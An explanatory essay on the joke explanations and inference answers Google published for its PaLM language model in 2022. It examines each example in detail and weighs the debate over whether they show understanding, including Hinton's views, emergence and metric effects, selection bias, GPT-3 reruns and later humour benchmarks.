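# PaLM's joke explanations of April 2022 and what people concluded from them

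## What Google showed in April 2022

PaLM (Pathways Language Model) is a large language model that Google announced on 4 April 2022. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which was more than three times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time. Along with results in translation, programming and arithmetic, Google published a small set of jokes written by its researchers, with PaLM's explanations of them. Some readers saw the explanations as a sign of understanding. Others doubted that so few examples, possibly chosen because they were successful, could show much. Some people also moved their forecasts of when AI would reach human-level ability to earlier dates.

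In Google's announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, the engineers Narang and Chowdhery (2022) write that PaLM's training text included web documents, books, Wikipedia, conversations and program code, and that 22% of it was in languages other than English. They report that PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 common English-language tests. At the end of their passage on reasoning, they describe joke explanation as a task that requires several steps of logic, knowledge of the world and a deep grasp of language at once, and say PaLM produced "high quality explanations for novel jokes not found on the web".

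### Prompting with worked examples

Google's researchers used few-shot prompting to get PaLM to explain jokes, without retraining it. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples, called exemplars, before the new question, and the model continues the pattern. A prompt with two exemplars is called "two-shot", and one with eight is called "eight-shot".

In ordinary few-shot prompting, each exemplar consists of a question and a bare answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one exemplar, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first states that two cans of three make six balls and that five plus six is 11. The new question is about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought six more.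 The model answered 27 after the bare exemplar, but after the one with working it wrote that 23 minus 20 is 3 and that 3 plus 6 is 9, the correct answer.

Wei and colleagues tested two simple explanations for why the extra text helped, using PaLM and LaMDA, an earlier Google model. If the steps merely gave the model more tokens to compute with, a row of dots in their place should have worked as well. If they merely helped the model access relevant knowledge, they should have worked as well after the answer as before it. Both variants scored about the same as answers without steps, so the benefit depended on the model writing meaningful steps before it answered.

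The method was demonstrated mainly on GSM8K, a benchmark of thousands of grade-school maths word problems. With eight chain-of-thought exemplars, PaLM solved 58% of them. The previous best was 55%, from a GPT-3 model with further training on 7,500 problems, an external calculator and a verifier, which is a second model that scores candidate solutions. Narang and Chowdhery put the average for children aged 9 to 12, for whom the problems are written, at 60%. PaLM's three-point lead over the earlier model was small. Its own improvement was more striking, since it scored more than twice as high with chain-of-thought exemplars as when it gave only answers. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, have since recorded a best score of 99.2% on MATH-500, a harder set of problems. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes many text-only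 reasoning tests in mathematics, science and coding as saturated, or too easy to tell the best models apart.

### Six jokes and five questions

The joke explanations appear in the research paper behind the announcement, *PaLM: Scaling Language Modeling with Pathways*, beside a second group of examples. Its authors called this second group inference chaining, meaning questions that can only be answered by linking several unstated facts in the right order. They wrote six jokes and five inference questions for these two groups.

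Every prompt used the same two examples. It opened with "I will explain these jokes:" and gave two old one-liners, each followed by a short explanation. One was about kleptomaniacs who take things literally, and the other recommended borrowing from pessimists because they never expect the money back. The new joke came next, and PaLM wrote the continuation.

The inference prompt was built the same way. In its first example, John's children burst in with breakfast on Father's Day 2022, and the question is whether John was born before Barack Obama's inauguration. The example answer is that the inauguration was 13 years earlier, in 2009, and the children are old enough to talk, so John would have become a father before he was ten if he had been born after it. In the second, Sam's friends laugh as they recall his "amazing" performance of "Chopsticks", a very simple piano piece. The example answer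 is that the praise is sarcastic, so Sam probably did not study piano at Juilliard. Each example answer ends with "The answer is" followed by the conclusion, as do PaLM's own answers.

The authors say they wrote the exemplars before evaluating anything and never changed them after seeing output. All the printed explanations and answers came from the 540-billion-parameter model by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. Each prompt therefore yields one output, so the authors could not have drawn twenty samples and printed the best. This doesn't rule out that they tried more jokes than they printed.

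The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it's great at analyzing them* (2022) reproduced Google's caveat that the jokes were new but shared "abstract premises with existing jokes", among them wordplay, humorous analogies and reversed expectations. This limits the claim. PaLM could not have copied explanations of these particular jokes from the web, but its training text may well have included many explanations of jokes with the same mechanisms. The kleptomaniac exemplar also opens by naming its mechanism, wordplay, which gives the model a pattern for explaining the next pun.

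The two tasks also differ in how easily a reader can check the result. Inference chaining is in effect chain-of-thought prompting with general knowledge in place of arithmetic. The written steps lead towards an answer, such as the name of a city, which a reader can look up. A joke explanation is itself the final output and has no answer key, so a reader has to decide how much of the joke it accounts for.

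### What PaLM supplied for the jokes

For the announcement, Google chose a joke that is not among the six and again used a two-shot prompt. The SuperDataScience podcast episode *PaLM* includes a full reading of it. In the joke, Google has hired "an eloquent whale" for its TPU team, and the whale has shown the team how to communicate "between two different pods". A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is a chip that Google designs for machine learning. *Podracer architectures for scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a TPU pod as a collection of TPU cores on a shared high-speed network. Google had just trained PaLM on 6,144 chips in two such pods, so the joke probably refers to the model's own training.

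PaLM's explanation began with the chips, then gave both meanings of "pod". It ended by stating that the whale can communicate between two groups of whales, while the speaker pretends the whale can communicate between two groups of TPUs. Tech Brew's *Google debuts a 540 billion parameter language model that outperforms GPT-3* (2022) also explained the punchline by the double meaning of "pod".

One of the six jokes in the paper works differently. The speaker is planning to fly home to visit family on 6 April. The speaker's mother says "Oh great", because the stepfather's poetry reading is that night. The speaker ends the joke with "So now I'm flying in on April 7th." PaLM wrote that the mother is trying to get the speaker to attend the reading, but the speaker does not want to go and is therefore moving the flight to the next day.

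| Joke | What a reader must know or infer | In PaLM's explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Whale | TPUs are chips that Google uses for machine learning | Yes |
| Whale | "Pod" means a group of TPUs and also a group of whales | Yes |
| Whale | The punchline swaps one meaning for the other | Yes |
| Whale | Linking two pods of chips is a real engineering problem, so the team has a use for the advice | No |
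| Flight | A traveller who arrives on the 6th will have to go to the reading | Only by implication |
| Flight | The new date falls just after the reading | Yes |
| Flight | The speaker changed the date in order to miss it | Yes |
| Flight | An evening of a stepfather's poetry may be a trial for the guest | No |
| Flight | The mother meant the news as an attraction, and it had the opposite effect | No |

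The whale joke mostly requires knowing two senses of "pod", both of which are in reference books. PaLM's explanation blurred a detail, because in the joke the whale teaches the engineers, while in the explanation it does the communicating itself. The flight joke has no pun. It depends on the speaker wanting to avoid the poetry reading, which a reader has to infer from the order of events and the word "so". PaLM stated that motive outright. But it made the mother pushier than she is, since she only passes on the news with pleasure, and it left out the mismatch between her enthusiasm and the speaker's reply, which is where most people would find the humour.

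The other five explanations are uneven in the same way. In one joke, the speaker gets excited at the smell of food and alert at the doorbell, and has a girlfriend who is ecstatic to see someone she saw five hours ago. PaLM said the joke is about dogs, though the joke never mentions them, but it did not add that the couple are a good match because both act like dogs. In another, the speaker sits down at 5:00 PM to write a paper, plays with a language model for "10 minutes" and finds that it is 9:30. PaLM recognized the theme that time flies when you're having fun, and worked out that four and a half hours had passed. Another joke is a riddle about the difference between a zebra and an umbrella, and the answer is a plain definition of each. PaLM called it an anti-joke, since the listener expects something funny and gets the obvious.

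Two jokes depend on technical knowledge. In the first, the speaker isn't frightened by *War and Peace*, having once had to review the "CL" for an intern's whole project on the intern's last day. CL stands for "change list", Google's term for a set of code changes sent for review. PaLM's explanation correctly mentioned reviewing code, although the joke never mentions code, and compared the two tasks, describing both as daunting.

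The explanation of the second joke has the most serious gap. The joke's speaker tried 10,000 random restarts of a neural network, was accused of overfitting, and concludes that "no good seed goes unpunished". PaLM's explanation links this to the proverb about good deeds and describes a seed as a number that starts off a random number generator. It then defines a good seed as one that produces a good random number generator, which is wrong here. The speaker's good seed is a starting point, found by trying thousands, from which the network happens to score well. A colleague would therefore complain of overfitting, meaning that the result fits the test at hand and will not hold up elsewhere. PaLM's explanation leaves out this accusation, so it doesn't explain why the seed was "punished".

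### What PaLM supplied for the inference questions

The cleanest of the inference answers concerns Trevor, who has long wanted to see "the mountain with all of the heads on it" and finally drives there. The question asks for the capital of the state directly east of the one he is in. A reader must recognise Mount Rushmore from a childish description, place it in South Dakota, assume that Trevor has arrived, move one state east to Minnesota and recall its capital. PaLM wrote one true sentence for each of these steps except Trevor's arrival, which it left unstated, and answered "St. Paul".

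The Louvre question needs a longer chain of inferences. Michael is in front of the most famous painting at a very famous museum in France, and the artist reminds him of his favourite childhood cartoon character. The task is to name the country of origin of the thing this character usually holds in his hand. The intended reasoning goes from the Louvre to the *Mona Lisa*, then to Leonardo da Vinci, and then, through the shared first name, to Leonardo of the *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*, who fights with a katana, a Japanese sword.

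PaLM correctly answered "Japan", but its reasoning included false statements. It identified the painting and the painter correctly, then wrote that "Leonardo da Vinci" is also the name of the cartoon's main character. The turtle is just called Leonardo, and he is one of four heroes. PaLM added that Leonardo da Vinci is from Italy, which is true of the painter but irrelevant to the question, and that he usually holds a katana. The reasoning works if the turtle's name is put into the katana sentence, so the right answer was not an accident. PaLM had made the unusual link between a Renaissance painter and a cartoon, and had identified the right weapon and country. But it treated the painter and the turtle as one figure, an error that a marker who checked only the final answer would miss.

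PaLM reached another correct answer through a worse step. Jennifer looks out of her window at a cloud below her, unbuckles her seatbelt and goes to the bathroom, and PaLM was asked whether she is probably travelling at more than 300 miles per hour. It inferred from the cloud that she was on an aeroplane and answered "yes", but it gave the speed of a commercial aeroplane as about 300 miles per hour. Airliners cruise at 500 miles per hour or more. If PaLM's figure were right, a confident "yes" would not follow, so the written reasoning does not support the conclusion, even after a charitable correction of names.

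Correct answers with flawed reasoning were rare in the one systematic count from that time. Wei and colleagues read a random sample of 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions to GSM8K problems and found two that had reached the right number by coincidence. Two of PaLM's five inference answers had flawed reasoning, which is a much higher share, but five questions are far too few to estimate a rate, and the tasks and models differ.

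The last two questions have less definite answers. In one, the speaker felt "a particular color" on hearing that a grandmother was in the hospital and another color when a driver cut in, and asks what the two colors would make together. PaLM took sadness as blue and anger as red and answered "purple", which fits both English color idioms and the way paints mix. The other question describes a man named Guido who keeps looking up variable scope, a basic programming concept, while writing in Python, and asks whether he could possibly be Guido van Rossum. PaLM replied that van Rossum created Python and would not need to look this up, so the answer was "no". The repeated lookups are good evidence that the man is someone else, but the question was whether he could be van Rossum, and people do look up things they once designed.

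## The case that explaining a joke shows understanding

Google's announcement implied that PaLM understood jokes but did not say so. Narang and Chowdhery listed "deep language understanding" among the requirements for explaining a joke and left readers to conclude that PaLM had it. They also praised the model's "natural language understanding", but that is the field's usual term for skills such as reading comprehension.

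Within days, journalists concluded that PaLM understood the jokes it explained. The Next Web called its ability to understand humour a step toward human-level intelligence. On 11 April, the news site Infobae (2022) wrote that by explaining the jokes the system "shows that it understands the joke". The Decoder's *Google PaLM* was more reserved, attributing most of the claims about the model's abilities to Google and referring only to "simple jokes".

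Sebastian Ruder, a researcher in natural language processing, gave the best-informed praise. His newsletter *PaLM, DALL-E 2, Chinchilla, Chain-of-thought prompting, Values and Culture in NLP* (2022) covered PaLM's benchmark results in two sentences. He wrote that some of the qualitative examples impressed him most, and he singled out the joke explanations. He had not expected current models to be able to explain jokes, and had thought even detecting sarcasm and irony was far out of reach. His heading was "This Model Can Understand Your Jokes", but he called the evidence anecdotal. He thought it showed a need for better benchmarks, not that the tasks were solved.

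Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was enthusiastic about PaLM in *Import AI 291* but did not mention its joke explanations. He singled out its sudden improvements in reasoning and reading comprehension, and the gains from chain-of-thought prompting, which he was willing to call reasoning.

### From a good explanation to understanding

Readers who took the jokes as a sign of understanding mostly left their argument unstated. It can be put in five steps:

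1. A joke leaves its point unstated.
2. To state the point, an explainer has to supply what the joke omits: facts about the world, a guess at what the speaker wants, and the expectation that the punchline overturns.
3. The jokes were new, so PaLM could not have looked up their explanations.
4. PaLM stated the point of several of them correctly.
5. Its explanations are therefore evidence that it understood those jokes.

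The flight joke supports this argument better than the puns do, because no dictionary entry could have supplied the speaker's motive.

The conclusion is only that the explanations are evidence of understanding. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely a system that understands jokes is to explain a new one correctly than a system that doesn't. If, to use invented figures, the first would succeed nine times in ten and the second three times in ten, one good explanation would triple the odds that the system understands jokes (0.9 divided by 0.3). If both would succeed nine times in ten, a good explanation would leave the odds unchanged.

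On the same figures, a bad explanation divides the odds of understanding by seven, because a system that understands jokes fails with probability 0.1 and a system that lacks this understanding fails with probability 0.7. PaLM failed in this way on the neural-network joke, where it didn't explain why the good seed was "punished". This failure is weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests, because a person with an excellent sense of humour who had never trained a neural network would fail too. The odds also can't simply be multiplied by three for each success, because several of the jokes are puns, and a system that had learned one good method of explaining puns would get all of them right.

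Most of the disagreement is about how often a system without understanding could produce explanations as good as PaLM's. A handful of jokes persuades people who think this would almost never happen, but more jokes of the same sort would do little to persuade people who think it would happen often.

### Hinton's criterion

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the best-known person to have put the number close to zero. He worked at Google when PaLM appeared and left in May 2023. That month, in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he recalled using PaLM a year or two earlier. He said explaining jokes had been his "litmus test" of whether such systems really understood what was going on, and he was "slightly shocked" that PaLM passed. He told Lazarus (2023) the same story in *The godfather of AI*, again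 using the word "shocked".

Hinton chose his test before he saw the result, which counts in his favour, because someone who picks a criterion after seeing what a model can do can always pick one that it meets or one that it fails. But the surprise that he and Ruder felt shows mainly that they had underestimated what language models could write, not that they were right about what the task requires. Many people thought that playing chess at a high level required general intelligence, until programs without any did it by searching through millions of positions. Hinton also did not say in either interview how many jokes he tried or how often PaLM failed, so his verdict adds an expert's impression to Google's printed examples but no data that others could check.

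Hinton offered a reason why a program trained to predict text should come to understand it. Critics often describe language models as autocomplete, the phone feature that suggests the next word. In the PBS interview, Hinton accepted the description and replied that really good autocomplete needs to understand what somebody is saying. Stock phrases are enough to continue "once upon a", but they are little help in continuing a new joke with a correct explanation of why it is funny. Training favours any internal processing that improves the prediction.

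In 2025 he added an argument from compression, which Radical Blog's *Is AI Creative?* prints among excerpts from a public discussion. He estimated that OpenAI's model GPT-4 had about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, but it knew far more than any one person. He argued that it must have found relationships between different pieces of knowledge to fit so much into so few connections. This is a reason to expect some general structure inside such models, but it doesn't establish whether PaLM used that structure on any particular joke.

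Hinton returned to the jokes in June 2026, nearly 14 minutes into an episode of the *Big Technology Podcast*. The host describes the interview in Kantrowitz (2026), *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. Hinton says that Google's early chatbots "could understand why a joke was funny", and that this "had always been a criterion for me" of real understanding (transcribed by CEOInterviews in *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*). He adds that anyone who understands why a joke is funny has to understand quite a lot.

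That last remark is hard to dispute, but it presupposes that the chatbots understand jokes, which is what the test was supposed to establish. In 2023 Hinton had said that PaLM could *explain* why a joke was funny, which anyone could confirm by reading the output. In the 2026 version the chatbots *understand* why it is funny.

In the same interview he rejected the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", a critics' phrase for systems that use statistics to string words together without understanding what they mean. In a clip from the episode, also transcribed by CEOInterviews, he calls this view "complete nonsense", arguing that nobody can answer a question without understanding it.

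Doing a task well does not always show understanding. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes a counterexample in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). An AI system did well at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still do the task when researchers removed the diagrams, because the wording of the questions was correlated with the right answers. Mitchell compares such cases to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was watching the questioner's face for an unconscious signal to stop.

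A lucky correlation is less likely to produce a good joke explanation than a correct multiple-choice answer, because a paragraph that has to name the right motive in a new joke can go wrong in many more ways. Hinton's rule is therefore more plausible for the flight joke than for questions in general. It would be more plausible still if the model passed a control of the sort Mitchell asks for. Researchers could replace "pods" with "groups" in the whale joke, which destroys the pun, and see whether the model still explains the missing double meaning.

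### Learned patterns of explanation

The main objection is that PaLM could have learned to explain jokes from the explanations in its training text, which follow patterns. Someone explaining a pun says that it is a play on words, gives both senses of the ambiguous word and says which one the punchline uses. A model that has learned this pattern needs only the two senses to fill it in.

The riddle about the zebra and the umbrella, which Infobae chose as its proof, fits the objection well. PaLM correctly explained it as an anti-joke, but the same explanation would be correct, word for word, for almost any other anti-joke, and it mentions neither animals nor rain. PaLM had to recognise the type of joke, but then had nothing left to work out. It treated the neural-network joke the same way, with a worse result, since it named the proverb and defined "seed", as an explanation of a pun should,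 but still missed the point.

The flight joke is harder to account for in this way. To apply the general pattern of a speaker making an excuse to avoid something dull, PaLM had to work out that the speaker wanted to avoid the reading and moved the flight to do so.

Kalvapalle (2025) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* that Hinton argued in a June 2025 debate at the University of Toronto that language models understand language and do not merely regurgitate it. He also held that they are "quite close" to humans in consciousness. He was debating Nick Frosst, his former student and a co-founder of Cohere, a company that builds language models. Frosst rated the models "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree".

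In the excerpts on Radical Blog, which belongs to an investor in Cohere, Hinton says that Frosst thinks the models mimic their training data, while he himself thinks they have used the data to see relationships. Frosst makes a narrower claim there, that a model's knowledge comes from its initial training on text and that later training with human feedback only brings it out. They were discussing creativity at that point, and neither mentioned jokes.

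Applied to jokes, "mimicking" and "seeing relationships" are less opposed than they sound. The recipe for puns is itself a fairly abstract relationship, and people use it to explain puns too. Whether PaLM was mimicking in Frosst's sense depends on whether the pattern it learned works only on jokes that resemble those in the training text or also on jokes with unfamiliar mechanisms. The six jokes can't show which is true, because Google itself described their premises as shared with existing jokes.

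Hinton has a fair reply to anyone who bases the objection on PaLM's errors. At the Toronto event, which Pique Newsmagazine covered in *AI systems may make mistakes now but are quickly getting smarter*, he complained that when a system solves an easy problem and then fails a harder one, people say it could never reason. People also solve simple problems and fail at complicated ones. Likewise, a bad explanation of one joke does not discredit a good explanation of another.

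People disagree partly because "understanding" has more than one sense. In a behavioural sense, a system understands a joke if it can do what a person who gets the joke can do: explain it, answer questions about it and say which changes would ruin it. The printed explanations bear directly on this sense, although they test only the first of those abilities. In a more demanding sense, understanding depends on the process inside the model, for instance whether it represented the speaker's wish to avoid the poetry reading or only produced a sentence about it. Output alone is weak evidence about that process. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, reports that methods for explaining those mechanisms still lag behind what the models can do.

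"Getting" a joke can also mean finding it funny, which involves experience. *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?*, an article in the University of Bern's online magazine uniaktuell, distinguishes recognising that something is funny from being able to explain why, and describes humour as something people negotiate according to culture, relationship and occasion. In 2023 Hinton kept the question of experience separate, telling PBS that bringing in sentience "just clouds the issue". By June 2026 he was telling Kantrowitz that AI models are already conscious. The joke explanations give that claim very little support, since one can explain a joke without being amused by it.

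### Was the ability emergent?

Clark's heading for the sudden improvements was "discontinuous capability jumps". Later in 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues, a group that included members of the PaLM team, called such abilities "emergent". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In few-shot prompting, scores on an emergent ability typically stay at the level of random guessing up to some model size and then rise well above it. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists arithmetic with long numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among the original examples.

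Google's researchers reported sharp jumps in PaLM's performance on some tasks in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 150 tests for language models. But the average score over 58 of these tasks followed what Narang and Chowdhery call a log-linear trend, as it had for earlier models. Each time the number of parameters grew by a given factor, the average rose by about the same amount.

These findings are compatible. If the scores on ten tasks each jumped from 0 to 100 at a different model size, with the sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, their average would rise in equal steps of ten points and look much like a straight line. A smooth average therefore doesn't rule out jumps on single tasks, and it can't be used to predict which task's score will jump next.

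In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps might be a mirage produced by the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, all-or-nothing measures such as exact match show sharp rises where the model's probabilities for individual tokens improve smoothly. Suppose, for example, that a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right, and that each token's chance of being right is independent of the others and grows by ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in model size.

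| Relative model size | Chance that a given token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 34.9% |

The chance of getting a single token right rises steadily. The chance of getting the whole answer right is that number raised to the tenth power, so it stays close to zero for the three smallest models and then climbs to more than a third. A researcher who saw only the last column could easily report an emergent ability.

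A pass mark can also make steady improvement look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden score *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, where *s* is the model's size and *a* and *b* are constants, and a benchmark that records only whether *z* exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 50, three models that score 38, 48 and 58 are recorded as fail, fail and pass, although the score rises by ten points each time.

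This reply explains how smooth progress can produce a jump, but it does not show that every jump arose this way. Users often care about the all-or-nothing measure, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and forecasting that measure is still difficult because it requires knowing both the underlying smooth measure and where the threshold lies.

The dispute was still open in 2026. *Lost in Context* (2026) cites a 2025 work by Berti and colleagues in support of emergence, and describes an active debate over whether the changes are genuine transitions or effects of thresholds and task wording. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* credits Schaeffer and colleagues with showing that some apparent cases of emergence disappear under continuous metrics. Its own results are consistent with real transitions, but cover too narrow a range of models to be sure.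 *From Approximation to Emergence* proposes a stricter standard, under which a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds when the metric, test items and prompt are changed, and if the larger model is found to use a different internal mechanism.

Joke explanation has passed none of these checks because Google did not publish the data they require. Google also trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, but the caption to the joke examples mentions only the largest model. Readers therefore can't tell whether the 62-billion-parameter version would have explained the flight joke just as well or written nonsense about it.

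Even with those outputs, the result would depend on how they were marked. PaLM's explanation of the joke about the excitable couple identified the behaviour as that of dogs but left out that this makes the two a good match. A marker who gives a point for each element would award partial credit, while one who judges only whether PaLM got the joke would have to answer yes or no. If a smaller model had found one element fewer in every joke, the first marker would have given it a slightly lower score, while the second might have concluded that the larger model had an ability the smaller one lacked.

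## Doubts about the examples, and later tests of humour

Google's protocol kept the authors from choosing among outputs, but they could still have written 30 jokes and printed the six that PaLM handled best. They say they fixed "the full exemplar prompts" in advance. If that phrase means everything the model received, they had at least written the test jokes by then, but if it means only the two worked examples at the top, they may have gone on writing jokes until enough of them worked. Either way, the paper doesn't give the number of jokes they tried, and the whale joke in the announcement shows that Google had at least seven.

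The number of jokes tried matters a great deal. Suppose a model can explain only three jokes in ten. If its makers try six jokes, the chance that all six explanations are good is about 1 in 1,400. If they try 20, the chance of getting at least six good explanations to print is 58%.

Several of the printed explanations are flawed, which is some evidence against heavy selection. An author with many good outputs to choose from would probably not have kept the neural-network joke, where PaLM misdescribed the "good seed". This argument is weaker for the inference questions, because the final answers that PaLM reached through faulty steps could all be counted as correct. The authors may have selected those examples by their answers and overlooked the steps.

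Eleven items are also very few, however the authors chose them. If a strict marker had passed four of the six joke explanations, a 95% confidence interval for PaLM's success rate would run from 22% to 96%. The authors printed the outputs without scores, blind raters or human-written explanations for comparison. If they only wanted to show that a model could explain a new joke at all, one clear success was enough, but the journalists who wrote that PaLM understands jokes were claiming more.

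The lack of a human comparison matters most for the joke about reviewing an intern's "CL", or change list. Few people outside Google would know the term, so the joke tests vocabulary at least as much as humour. In one online discussion, a reader who needed the term explained could then think of three possible points to the joke, and found none of them very funny. The term may have been in PaLM's training data, since Google publishes its code-review guidelines, or PaLM may have inferred the meaning from "review" and "intern's whole project".

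The jokes were new in wording but not in type, so it is unclear whether PaLM would also have explained a sentence that was built like a joke but wasn't one. Every item was meant as a joke and came under the heading "I will explain these jokes", so no one would have noticed if the model found a joke in any sentence it was given.

### The same prompts on GPT-3

On 6 April 2022, two days after the announcement, a forum user ran all eleven prompts, with Google's exemplars, on a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002. To avoid cherry-picking, the user wrote down the plan before testing and kept the first result for each prompt, except for the zebra riddle, where GPT-3 returned nothing until the user added the word "Explanation:". Another user ran ten of the eleven items on GPT-3, introducing the jokes only with "Explain this Joke:".

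| Item | PaLM | GPT-3, run of 6 April | GPT-3, separate run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a paper | Time flies when you're having fun | Procrastination, losing track of time | Procrastination, losing track of time |
| Excitable couple | They behave like dogs | Opposite personalities | Different but compatible |
| Flight | Moved to avoid the reading | Moved to avoid the reading | Moved to avoid the reading |
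| Neural network | Names the proverb, misses the accusation | A lecture on training methods, no pun | Not tried |
| *War and Peace* | CL is code | CL is a cover letter | CL is the command line |
| Zebra and umbrella | Anti-joke | Both things protect you | The two words sound similar |
| Two colors | Purple | Green | A mix of the two |
| Guido | No | Possible, but cannot be inferred | Maybe |
| Louvre | Japan | France | Unknown |
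| Mount Rushmore | St. Paul | The capital of Nebraska, not named | No state named |
| Aeroplane | Yes | Cannot be inferred | No, despite a speed of 500–600 mph |

GPT-3 came much closer to PaLM on the jokes than on the inference questions. Its only respectable inference answers were about Guido, and those were arguably better than PaLM's flat "no".

The flight joke is the most interesting case because the argument that PaLM understands jokes relies on it most. GPT-3 gave the speaker's motive in both runs, although its first explanation also included a muddled account of mothers and daughters. Anyone who takes PaLM's explanation of this joke as a sign of understanding should say the same of GPT-3's.

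The reruns show that Google's questions were not easy for every large model of the time, but they can't measure how far ahead PaLM was. If Google did choose items on which PaLM had done well, that choice favoured PaLM. The settings also differed, since the first user had GPT-3 generate ten candidates and return the most likely one, whereas PaLM's text came from greedy decoding. One output per item is also weak evidence when the same model can interpret "CL" as a cover letter in one run and as the command line in another.

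### Marcus's objection and Alexander's reply

In his 2022 essay *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a more general doubt. He granted that newer models were more likely to get any given question right, but saw no reason to think they had acquired "cognitive models of the world". He argued that they had more text to match patterns against, and so would keep making elementary mistakes alongside their fluent successes. His collaborator Ernest Davis had just told GPT-3 that a cow died yesterday, asked when it would be alive again, and prompted the model to think step by step. GPT-3 replied that it would take a few hours to bury the cow and nine months for a new cow to be born. The essay mentions PaLM only in a list of models that Marcus thought had not solved such problems, and doesn't discuss its joke explanations.

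Marcus was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had taken six prompts that an earlier GPT-3 had failed and found that a newer version got four of them clearly right. Alexander saw a repeating pattern in which critics say a task requires true intelligence, a bigger model does it, and the critics move on to another task. In reply to Marcus's essay, Alexander argued that a small model's failures are weak evidence of what a much larger one will lack. He had also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and nobody would conclude that she lacked a faculty that adults have. He put the chance that models of the world emerge from scale alone at close to 50%. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day, and Alexander declined because he also expected them to.

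They therefore disagree more about what the failures imply than about whether they exist. Alexander is right that a list of failures doesn't show where improvement will stop. But as Davis pointed out, Alexander retried only the questions an old model had failed, so his retest couldn't show which questions the new model had got worse at. The GPT-3 reruns have a similar bias in the other direction, because their items came from PaLM's makers.

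Later in 2022 Alexander and Marcus argued over a test even smaller than Google's. Alexander had announced that he had won a bet about image generators after Google's Imagen passed three of his five prompts. A prompt counted as passed if one image in ten was right. Marcus objected in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* (2022) that even five heads in five tosses don't prove a coin is rigged, since a fair coin lands that way one time in 32. Alexander withdrew his claim to have won, but maintained that the result was "some evidence". PaLM's joke explanations seem to be some evidence too, although PaLM had only one try at each joke.

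### Comparing models with people

Within months, Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) published a larger test in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, which described Google's joke explanations as a qualitative exploration and set out to measure the ability. The test used 704 cartoons from the weekly contest in which readers of *The New Yorker* write captions. In the matching task, a model has to pick a cartoon's real caption from five, where the other four are finalists from other contests. In the ranking task, it has to tell a finalist from a weaker entry for the same cartoon. In the third, it has to explain the joke.

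The researchers later added the May 2023 version of GPT-4, which matched 84.5% of captions correctly, compared with 94% for people. GPT-4 had some advantage because it worked from written descriptions of the cartoons, including notes on what was odd about them, while people had only the pictures. The researchers also ran the kind of control that Mitchell's diagram case shows is needed. A model that saw the captions without the cartoon scored 19.4%, about the same as guessing, so the captions alone did not reveal the answer.

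The ranking results were less clear-cut. GPT-4 agreed with the crowd's ratings in 73.3% of cases, while people agreed with them in 83.7%. But GPT-4 and a specially trained GPT-3 both predicted the magazine editors' choices better than people did. Ranking tests both understanding of a joke and knowledge of an audience's taste.

Crowdworkers chose the better of two unlabelled explanations. They preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3's in 93% of cases, and a human's to GPT-4's in 67.7%. In an earlier round against the specially trained GPT-3, they had preferred the human explanation 87.8% of the time, so the gap had narrowed by 2023. Where all three raters chose the human explanation, GPT-4 had usually misread the scene. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a man in a cave and say they are not fans of modern architecture. GPT-4's explanation sounded plausible but took the hole, rather than the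 cave, to be the modern building.

### Sentences with the joke taken out

Hessel and colleagues, like Google, asked for explanations only of real jokes. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, also tried broken ones, on the ChatGPT of January to March 2023. They first asked it repeatedly for a joke, and more than 90% of the 1,008 jokes it produced were repeats of the same 25, all of which are easy to find online. It explained 23 of these 25 correctly, though memory could account for much of that score. One of its two failures was on a small variation of a famous joke, in which the chicken crosses the playground "to get to the other slide". ChatGPT missed the echo of "other side" and wrote about slides in baseball.

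ChatGPT's explanation of a joke that made no sense is more revealing. ChatGPT had itself produced the joke, a riddle in which a cookie goes to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized". When the researchers asked why this was funny, it replied that the word was a pun on "categorized" and built an explanation on that. The question, like Google's prompt, presupposed that the joke was funny, which makes the error easier to understand.

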